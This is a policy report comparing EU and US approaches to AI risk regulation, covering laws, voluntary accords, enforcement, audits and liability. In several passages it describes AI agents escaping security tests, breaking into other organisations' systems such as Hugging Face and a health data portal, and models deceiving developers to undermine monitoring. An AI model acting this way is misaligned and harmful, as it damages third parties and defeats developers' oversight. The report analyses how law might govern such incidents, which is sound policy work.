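SB 53 deals with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that a model contributes to by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. It does not cover discrimination against job applicants, however many people are affected.

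A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things:

- how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
- how it reduces such risks, and how it reviews those measures before release
- how it uses outside assessors
- how it protects unreleased models from theft
- how it identifies and responds to serious incidents
- how it manages risks from models it uses internally, including a model that gets round human oversight

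SB 53 requires the developer to follow its own framework but does not set a limit on any of these risks. Suppose a developer promises in its framework not to release a model that can break into more than 30 per cent of well-defended test networks. If it releases one that breaks into 35 per cent, it has broken the law. However, it may first raise its limit to 40 per cent and has 30 days to publish the change and its reasons, so the public might learn of the new limit only after the release.

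When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, including any part outsiders played in them. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models. Officials therefore receive some information about models that a company keeps for itself, which the EU's AI Act largely does not cover.

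### Which incidents must a developer report?

A frontier developer must tell the Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must inform a suitable authority within 24 hours.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. The table applies it to a hypothetical case in which an AI agent escapes from a security test, breaks into another company's servers and copies some files. Nobody is hurt, and the damage comes to $2 million.

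| Critical safety incident | Does the break-in count? |
|---|---|
| Theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's parameters, resulting in death or injury | No, because nobody touched the parameters |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real | No, because the damage is far below $1 billion |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
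| A model deceiving its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Only if the agent deceived its developer and the deception revealed such a risk |

The developer could probably keep this break-in from the state without violating the reporting rule. The victim might still find out, and data breach laws could apply. But officials who want to learn from near misses need reports of events like this one, in which a model gets out of control and does limited damage.

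SB 53 also protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about what they have reasonable cause to believe is a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give those who use it monthly updates. Employees in other roles have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

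### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025. That version would have prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to amend it. The 2026 amendments removed the prohibition and brought most of the act into line with SB 53.

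| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Developers with the main duties | Those with a frontier model and more than $500 million in revenue | The same |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
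| Its own whistleblower protection | Yes | No |

New York's shorter reporting deadline will matter most in an emergency, when officials may still be able to warn others. It applies only to events that meet the state's definition of a reportable incident, which is close to California's. Neither state approves models before release, and Congress could override both laws.

### The government asks for early access

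On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, reproduced in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, mainly in response to fears about cyberattacks. The order calls for classified tests of AI models and a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before release. The Al Habtoor Research Centre notes that the order expressly creates no licensing or clearance requirement. The order also sets up a clearinghouse where the government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can work together on software vulnerabilities.

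The president could not simply have made early access compulsory. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, a licensing scheme would have needed a new law or an existing one that authorized it, and the order cites no such law.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used an existing law for a narrower purpose, applying export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and its publicly available version, Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, describes the measure as a chaotic ban on use by foreigners. Anthropic withdrew the models for everyone, including Americans, probably because US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, and a company with millions of users cannot easily check everyone's nationality. The models became available again on 1 July.

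OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a few government-vetted organisations. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI objected to such a process becoming the long-term default but thought cooperating was the best way to get wider access.

### Is this licensing in practice?

The June order does not require developers to get permission before releasing a model or penalise those who release without it, as a licensing system normally would. Yet *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an analysis for the legal website Lawfare, calls the result a de facto licensing system. One company had lost its best products for almost three weeks, and another had let the government decide who could use its new models. This gave any developer who saw it a strong reason to seek official approval first, whether or not the law required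 it.

Think tanks with different political outlooks share this view. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive Center for American Progress, describes the framework as voluntary "in name only". The Foundation for American Innovation, which favours markets and technology, predicted an involuntary approval system when Trump signed the order, and its *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that this prediction came true.

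Two cases in one month are limited evidence. Outsiders do not know what would happen to a company that refused to take part, because the administration did not publish the framework it reportedly completed in early August. Conner lists basic open questions, including which models the framework covers, who may read it and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters in Brussels, where the AI Office can demand access to the same models. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to release the text so that Congress could use it to write a law.

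Some critics object more to how the government used its power than to the power itself. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases but calls the current system arbitrary and says it acts after the fact. The commentator suspects that the administration was continuing its quarrel with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, a guess that would have been easier to test against a published standard. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argues that the order set up the structure of a workable system but should have made it mandatory.

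### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the president and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. The two-page document, also titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, has four commitments. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets them out:

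1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors a model's capabilities and alignment, meaning whether it behaves as intended, during training and use. This includes cyber, biological and chemical risks. The company should also ensure that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team.** It checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
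3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** Someone independent of the company assesses whether the controls are working.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. Meta had refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, and xAI had signed only its safety chapter, but both accepted the shorter American Accord. Amazon and Microsoft signed the Code but not the Accord.

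The Accord has no penalties, and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. President Trump described the commitments as "morally binding." The Accord's text states that it may eventually make sense to turn them into law.

The Accord is more specific than the promises of 2023 about who must oversee whom within a company. The 2023 text called for outside testing of models, and the Accord adds an outside check on the company's own controls, without specifying how good those controls must be. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors, though Desai's firm sells such assessments.

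The Accord originally had no deadlines. In early October, the president created a task force under the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The task force met the six companies, and on 3 December the White House published the dates they had agreed on. The table is based on *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

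| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a roadmap, with dates, for technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and review compliance |

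These dates make the Accord easier to check, because outsiders will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor or published a roadmap. Outsiders will learn less about safety from them. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadlines with a signed contract and a plan, and the board meeting is only an aim.

### The bill that the Senate did not consider

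On the day of the signing, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill with mandatory duties, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, blocked it (Roll Call, 2026, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*).

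The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have had to:

- put safety plans in place
- give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release
- report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security

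Warner had asked for unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, so the result does not show how many senators opposed the bill. Cruz argued that the bill gave too much power to the board and the Commerce Department, and wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the differing state laws, and warned against legislating hastily while the US competed with China.

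Cruz was open to some regulation and was still negotiating the bipartisan safety bill with Thune and Klobuchar. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. But on the morning of Warner's attempt, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled.

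Some Republicans also supported new duties. Josh Hawley called for mandatory testing on national security grounds that same day. Earlier in September, John Kennedy had sought unanimous consent for an AI "kill switch" bill, which the Senate also blocked, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

### The case for self-regulation

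Supporters of self-regulation point out that developers know their models best. President Trump told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex systems, and that law enforcement could deal with people who misused them. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technology had already made an earlier congressional task force's proposals obsolete. On this view, the tests that a 2026 law requires might no longer reveal the main dangers by 2028.

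AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argues that practitioners should develop standards from experience. This process would be slower and messier than licensing, but it could adapt as models changed. Licensing can also protect established companies, because a start-up may not be able to afford the lawyers and delays. The paper also argues that heavy regulation in Europe has delayed products and discouraged investment.

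Letting officials approve models also carries a political danger. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that a government that can block a company's revenue can demand concessions unrelated to safety, including control over what a model may say. The June withdrawal makes this a serious concern, but it happened under a supposedly voluntary policy. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes the wider pattern as case-by-case intervention without clear rules. A law with published criteria and a right of appeal could limit officials more than the current arrangement does.

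The argument from expertise is strongest for technical detail, because few legislators could say how to test whether a model will help someone make a pathogen. It is weaker for basic duties, since a rule that companies must report break-ins does not depend on the latest testing method. Whether the worry about start-ups applies depends on how legislators write the law. SB 53, for example, applies most of its duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

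### The case for binding duties

Critics of self-regulation argue that companies suffer only part of the harm their mistakes cause. Senator Brian Schatz, a sponsor of Warner's bill, asked whether companies about to go public would put safety ahead of their share price. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, says the American people bear the consequences of unsafe decisions made in the race between developers. Pascal wants legal liability and regulation to change developers' incentives.

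Competition can also lead a company to release a model before testing it as much as it would like. Suppose two developers would each prefer to spend three more months on testing, but each expects to lose customers if it alone waits. Both may then release early, although both would have accepted a rule that made everyone wait. A voluntary pledge helps only if each trusts the other to keep it.

This may be one reason executives have asked for regulation, as PBS News reported in *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). OpenAI has called for mandatory national legislation, according to TechTarget's *The AI safety crunch and how enterprises should deal with it* (2026). Developers may also want a single federal law because it could spare them a different set of duties in each state. The vice president nevertheless defended working with companies instead of regulating them, according to *White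 House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the administration's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

### What did the agent incidents of 2026 add?

OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a security test, and other developers have reported similar incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases of unauthorised access by September, and Meta disclosed a test in which a model reached beyond its test environment.

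Supporters of self-regulation can point out that the companies disclosed these incidents themselves. The Accord's promise about hacking then addressed the problem directly, only about two months after the first disclosures, and Congress had not passed anything in that time.

But companies that disclose voluntarily choose what to disclose and when. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that an OpenAI agent entered an Australian health data portal in June and that the government was not told until September. Warner's bill would have given OpenAI at most 30 days to tell the American safety board but, as reported, would not have required it to tell Australia. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, says voluntary reports have "proven insufficient" and wants mandatory reporting, power to investigate serious incidents and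 more information about models that companies use internally.

According to Duball, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face attack, and that executives had pressed for faster testing. An internal safety team of the kind the Accord requires could meet the same resistance. The independent board committee is a better safeguard because staff could take a warning past the executives, but it would work only if the directors were willing to delay a product.

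SB 53 was already in force when the incidents happened, so they do not test self-regulation alone. The law required OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to publish and follow safety frameworks, yet their models still escaped. Its reporting rule may not have covered most of the break-ins, because they caused no known deaths or injuries. If its definitions are too narrow, a binding law can therefore fail to cover the same events that a voluntary promise would.

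Early access would not necessarily have prevented the break-ins either. The June order gives the government up to 30 days with a model before release, and Warner's bill would have given the board at least 45. But an agent can escape from a test months before it is ready for release. Security standards that apply during training and testing would address that danger more directly. Warner's bill would have let the board set and enforce such standards, while under the Accord each company sets its own.

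## Who checks that risks are managed, and does it work?

In the EU, public authorities supervise AI under one law and can impose large fines. In the US, state attorneys general, federal agencies and courts apply many different laws. Neither side can yet show that its checks reduce harm. The EU has hardly begun to enforce its rules. The most closely studied American law, which covers hiring algorithms in New York City, has produced few published audits and has rarely been enforced.

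### Supervisors in the EU

Most enforcement of the AI Act falls to the member states. The table shows how the amended Act divides the work.

| Body | What it supervises |
|---|---|
| National market surveillance authorities | Most AI systems |
| National notifying authorities | Notified bodies, the outside assessors of some high-risk systems |
| National fundamental rights authorities, such as equality bodies | Respect for rights in the use of listed high-risk systems |
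| AI Office | General-purpose models, and some AI systems |
| European Data Protection Supervisor | AI that EU institutions use |

If pupils complained in 2028 that the exam-marking software treated them unfairly, the market surveillance authority could demand the provider's technical documentation and order it to correct or withdraw the software. An equality body could ask for the same documents and, if those were inconclusive, request a test of the software. Until the high-risk rules start in December 2027, national authorities can act only on the prohibited practices and the transparency duties.

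The AI Omnibus moved supervision of some AI systems from national authorities to the AI Office. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) explains that the office now supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. A national authority therefore supervises the exam company's marking software if the company builds it on another developer's model, but the AI Office generally supervises marking software that the model's developer sells. The office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers, and companies that suspect their model's supplier of breaking the rules.

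Member states had until 2 August 2025 to appoint their authorities. By 17 June 2026, only nine of the 27 had appointed both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI. Twelve had appointed one of the two or had announced or proposed their choices, and six had appointed neither. Germany and France were among those still waiting for legislation. All 27 had named their fundamental rights authorities.

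In a later count, *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) lists 41 market surveillance authorities in 30 European countries. The total does not show how many countries are ready, because one country can have many authorities, and Ireland alone has 15. The European Commission warns in *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* that it may start legal proceedings against states that missed the deadline.

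Outside assessors are also scarce. White & Case reports that, for a transitional period, some notified bodies already working under other product laws may assess high-risk AI while they wait for approval under the AI Act. This should reduce delays, but experience in testing lifts or medical devices does not prepare an assessor to look for discrimination.

The AI Office has few people for its task. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). By late September, The New York Times put the AI safety unit at about 40, as Uuk reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026). The office has sent questions to more than 30 companies, several of which employ thousands.

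### How large are the EU's fines?

The AI Act sets each maximum fine as a fixed sum or a share of worldwide annual turnover. For large companies, the higher figure applies. The table shows the maximum fines for a company with a turnover of €50 billion.

| Breach | Maximum fine | For this company |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | €35 million or 7% | €3.5 billion |
| Most other duties, including those for high-risk systems and transparency | €15 million or 3% | €1.5 billion |
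| Duties of general-purpose model providers | €15 million or 3% | €1.5 billion |
| Giving authorities false or misleading information about an AI system | €7.5 million or 1% | €500 million |

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports a 3 per cent maximum fine for model providers. This maximum also applies to a provider that ignores a request for information or refuses access to a model.

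By early December 2026, neither the Commission nor any national authority appears to have imposed a fine under the Act. A large fine deters companies less if they do not expect to pay it. A company that sees a 1-in-1,000 chance of a €1.5 billion fine faces an expected cost of €1.5 million, which may be less than it would spend on compliance.

### Who enforces the rules in the US?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices in most industries, whether or not they involve AI. In 2023 it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition without testing its accuracy and wrongly flagging customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid agreed not to use the technology for five years. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it can seek penalties if the company breaks the settlement.

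The FTC's priorities change with the administration. In December 2025 it cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI could write fake product reviews, and cited President Trump's AI Action Plan. Duball noticed that the FTC was missing from the president's list of agencies that would deal with misuse of frontier models. Since an executive order of April 2025, federal agencies have also given low priority to unintended discrimination, leaving states and private lawsuits to address more of it.

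State attorneys general enforce consumer protection and discrimination law, and most of the new state laws on AI. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general that its AI lending model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The settlement also required Earnest to set up a system for assessing and controlling the risks of its models. Massachusetts has no general AI law that requires such a system, so this duty comes from a settlement under older law and applies only to Earnest.

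| Law | Enforcer | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Texas's AI act | Attorney general, after 60 days to correct the problem | $200,000 for a violation that the company cannot correct |
| California's privacy rules | Privacy agency or attorney general | About $8,000 per intentional violation |
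| New York City's hiring law | City consumer and worker protection department | $1,500 per violation per day |

A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in less than 11 minutes. The EU's maximum fine for a model provider of that size is about 11 days of revenue. American penalties can add up over many violations, but those under state frontier-model laws would not by themselves cost a large developer much, and a lawsuit could cost it far more.

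### Who compensates the victims?

Fines go to the state, so people who suffer harm have to claim compensation separately. In 2022 the Commission proposed a directive to make such claims easier when AI was involved. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. It would also have required courts, under certain conditions, to presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

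The EU adopted a new Product Liability Directive in 2024 that explicitly covers software, including AI. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. The court will presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses, or if the product did not meet a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. A provider that does not meet its duties under the AI Act could therefore find it harder to defend itself in court.

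The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, so a patient could claim if defective software missed a stroke. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, which rules out claims by a pupil who lost a university place through a wrong grade or a job applicant rejected by biased software. They must rely on other national laws and often have to prove what went wrong inside a system they cannot see. The withdrawn proposal would have helped them most. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained this autumn that the Commission had neglected AI liability, and Uuk reports that other members want to add liability provisions to close gaps in the AI Act.

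American claimants use state law on negligence and defective products, as well as discrimination law. They can combine their claims in class actions and demand internal documents before trial, which European courts have traditionally allowed much less. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a rejected job applicant sued the supplier of hiring software instead of the employers. A federal court let the case proceed in 2024, and in 2025 it allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim. When it made these decisions, the court had not decided whether the software discriminated.

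OpenAI faces a class action over the attack on Hugging Face. According to Duball, the legal group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow filed it in a California court under the state's law against computer intrusion. They argue that the models' autonomy does not excuse OpenAI. Another California law, in force since January 2026, supports them by ruling out the defence that an AI caused the harm on its own. But the intrusion law covers people who "knowingly" enter a computer system without permission, so OpenAI could argue that it did not know what its models were doing.

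Developers take the risk of lawsuits seriously enough to warn investors about it. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing mentions "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and says it is unclear which laws apply to harm from chatbots. This uncertainty may make developers more careful, but it gives them little guidance on which precautions would be enough.

### New York City's hiring law

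New York City's Local Law 144 is the best available test of compulsory AI audits. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates.

The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio, which compares the success rates of different groups. Suppose a retailer's software selects 21 of 150 men and 19 of 150 women. The rates are 14 and 12.7 per cent, so the impact ratio for women is 0.90. American agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 does not set a minimum, so even with a ratio of 0.5, the retailer could publish the result and keep using the software unless another law prohibited it.

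For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for audits and notices from 391 employers, as a job seeker might, about five months after the law took effect. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5 per cent) and notices from 13 (3 per cent).

The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two companies can therefore use identical software and only one may need an audit. Each employer decides whether the law covers its use of a tool and does not have to tell anyone. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders cannot distinguish an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law. They conclude that researchers cannot tell whether the law has reduced or increased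 discrimination.

Employers also have a reason not to publish audits. At $1,500 a day, the penalty for a single continuing violation is at most $547,500 a year, and the chance of having to pay it has been small. A published audit with poor results could lead to a much more expensive discrimination case.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found 44 reports containing 116 audits by November 2024, covering about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had found that 96 per cent of individual ratios were above that level, but the two figures are compatible because each audit contains many ratios.

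Many of the audits contained little information about how employers used the tools. The law lets an auditor combine data from several employers, so a company can publish an audit that includes data on few or none of its own applicants. The law also allows test data when there are too few real cases, and 16 per cent of the reports used test data. In one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function.

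Missing data were more common. In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose another 100 people applied to the retailer without stating their sex, and the software rejected them all. If at least 63 of them were women, the true impact ratio would be below 0.8, not 0.90. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70 per cent of the ratios they could check might be below 0.8 under the most unfavourable assumptions about applicants with missing data, and 28 per cent under a milder assumption. These figures do not show that the tools discriminated, but an audit with this much missing information cannot rule it out.

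The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, then examined how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. In an audit published in December 2025, the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. They also made test calls to the city's helpline, and 75 per cent never reached the responsible department.

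Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to complain to the employer. The city had taken the small number of complaints as a reason not to look further, although few applicants know that software has assessed them and a complaint could easily get lost. The city said it had limited resources and that there was no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to search for violations without a complaint or to investigate all the violations the comptroller had found.

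Enforcement may improve because the department has more money and staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the FTC. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects tougher enforcement and names algorithmic decisions as one of Levine's early priorities. The city also has trouble keeping track of its own AI. It relies on its agencies to report the tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

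The city barely enforced Local Law 144, so the law does not prove that compulsory audits cannot work. Its design also made enforcement difficult. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send audits to the authority, which would publish them in one place. The EU's database of high-risk systems will partly do this, and will include systems whose providers claim an exemption under Article 6(3). But a provider that decides its system is not on the high-risk list at all does not have to register it, so European authorities could face some null compliance too.

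### Who audits the auditors?

An audit is only as useful as the auditor's independence, access and standard. The table compares three kinds of outside check.

| | EU notified body | New York City bias auditor | Auditor under the White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses and pays? | Usually the provider | Usually the employer or the tool's supplier | The developer |
| What access does the auditor get? | Documents and test data, and the model if necessary | Not specified | Not specified |
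| What is the standard? | The AI Act's requirements | A calculation with no pass mark | Whether the company's own controls work |
| Who checks the auditor? | A national notifying authority | Nobody regularly | Nobody named |

Access is a particular problem in New York, where the law makes employers responsible for having their tools audited, but most employers rent those tools from a supplier. Neither the employer nor its auditor can usually inspect the training data or the software's inner workings, which the supplier holds. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the city's rules largely leave auditors to decide how to gain access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

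An auditor that depends on its clients for future work also has a reason to please them. Three firms, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI, produced more than half of the New York reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. One auditor, unnamed in the study, declared whether tools had "passed", and none of its published audits recorded a failure, though employers may not have published the failures. Some of the commentary also comes from the industry. Timko and Schmidt wrote their account of the comptroller's audit for DCI, which would gain business from stricter enforcement.

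The same caution applies to Desai, who heads an auditing firm. Desai's *Fortune* article criticises the Accord for not defining who may act as an auditor or how to handle conflicts of interest. The criticism is still sound, because a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls and then assesses them is judging its own work. If the developer excludes a serious risk from the assessment, customers may also take a favourable report as approval of the whole model. Desai wants auditors to disclose commercial ties, publish their methods and undergo independent quality reviews.

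Evidence from pollution auditing suggests that how auditors are paid may matter even more than disclosure. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment with 473 factories. For a randomly chosen group, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their emissions.

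A regulator could assign AI auditors in the same way and charge developers a fee. Repeating the measurements would be harder than it is for pollution, where an inspector can use the same instrument twice, because two AI evaluators may disagree about what to test. The Gujarat auditors also had a legal limit to measure against, and the Accord does not provide one.

### Do other risk management duties work?

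There are no data on whether the EU's rules for high-risk systems reduce harm, because those rules do not yet apply. Colorado repealed its impact assessment requirement before any company had to comply. California's privacy agency will not receive its first summaries of risk assessments until 2028. US federal agencies have withdrawn some AI systems under their new rules, but nobody has measured whether the remaining systems treat people better.

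Canada has more experience, having required federal departments since 2020 to complete and publish an algorithmic impact assessment before they automate many kinds of decision. These assessments record what officials expected to happen. No published evaluation appears to have compared the accuracy or fairness of decisions made with and without an assessment.

Pollution control offers better evidence on compulsory planning. Some US states require factories to write plans for reducing toxic waste, but generally do not force them to carry the plans out. In 2007 the economist Lori Bennear compared factories in states with and without such laws. The laws were associated with a roughly 30 per cent reduction in toxic releases, although the effect disappeared after about six years. Having to look for problems may lead companies to fix some of them, especially those that are cheap to fix, even if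 nobody orders them to.

Bennear could measure this because American factories must report their toxic releases every year, whether or not their state requires a plan. Employers do not have to report how often their software wrongly rejects people, and hospitals do not publish every emergency that their triage software misses. Regulators could collect such figures before a new duty starts and again afterwards. The EU still has a year to collect the first figures for hiring, credit and education before its high-risk rules apply.

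## Where do the two approaches agree, and where do they differ?

The EU and the US recommend much the same steps for managing AI risk. The EU will require private companies to take most of them before they sell a high-risk system, while US law leaves many companies free to decide whether to take them.

### One hiring tool in three cities

Suppose a company in Chicago sells three employers, in Berlin, Denver and Houston, software that ranks job applicants. Each employer receives 400 applications, half of them from women, and interviews the top 40. In each city, the top 40 includes 28 men and 12 women, or 14 per cent of the men who applied and 6 per cent of the women. Nobody intended this difference, which arose because the software learned to give little credit for part-time work, which more of the women than the men have done.

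The table shows what the AI laws in each place require.

| | Berlin | Denver | Houston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | AI Act | Colorado's 2026 act | Texas's AI act |
| Start | 2 December 2027 | 1 January 2027 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Supplier's duties | Manage risks, test, document, assess compliance, register the system, monitor it | Tell the employer about intended uses, training data and known limitations | Do not develop the software with intent to discriminate |
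| Employer's duties | Follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the software, keep logs, tell applicants | Tell applicants, explain rejections, offer human review | Do not use the software with intent to discriminate |
| What a rejected applicant can demand | An explanation of the software's role and the main elements of the decision | An explanation, correction of wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, human review | Nothing |

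The AI Act covers anyone who sells a system in the EU, including a supplier based in Chicago. That supplier must also appoint a representative in the EU whom the authorities can contact. A test that compares men and women with similar experience should reveal the problem with part-time work before the software ranks anyone in Berlin.

Until December 2027, a rejected job applicant in Berlin has to rely on older laws. EU data protection law restricts important decisions that software makes alone, and lets people ask about the logic behind them. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score can be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it, and the same reasoning could apply to a ranking that a recruiter simply follows. German equal treatment law lets the applicant claim compensation, normally within two months of the rejection. If she can show facts that suggest discrimination,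 the employer must prove there was none.

These older laws may remain her main protection after 2027 if the software qualifies for the exemption for systems already on the market.

Colorado's law has no exemption for small employers, and Zweifel-Keegan notes that it also covers non-profits. It applies only if the software materially influences the decision, and on 19 November the attorney general adopted rules on what counts as material influence. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, explains that the rules presume material influence if the decision-maker sees a score or ranking. The employer can rebut this presumption with evidence that a qualified person with enough time and authority independently reviewed other substantial information.

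If the Denver employer cannot rebut the presumption, it must explain the software's role within 30 days of rejecting an applicant. It has 15 days to answer a request for more information. If the applicant asks for a human review, the employer must confirm the request within 10 days and complete the review within 45, without using AI.

Colorado's law also gives the supplier a reason to test its product, because a court must divide the fault between supplier and employer if the software leads to unlawful discrimination under the state's existing laws. The law voids contract terms that shift liability for a company's own discrimination onto its business partner, though a supplier that has met its duties can still protect itself against uses it never intended.

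The duties have a fixed start date, but an employer that ignores them may not face immediate consequences. Staney reports that the rules were not yet final in early December, and that a court order in xAI's lawsuit suspends enforcement until two weeks after the judge's decision. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and companies usually have 60 days to correct a violation first.

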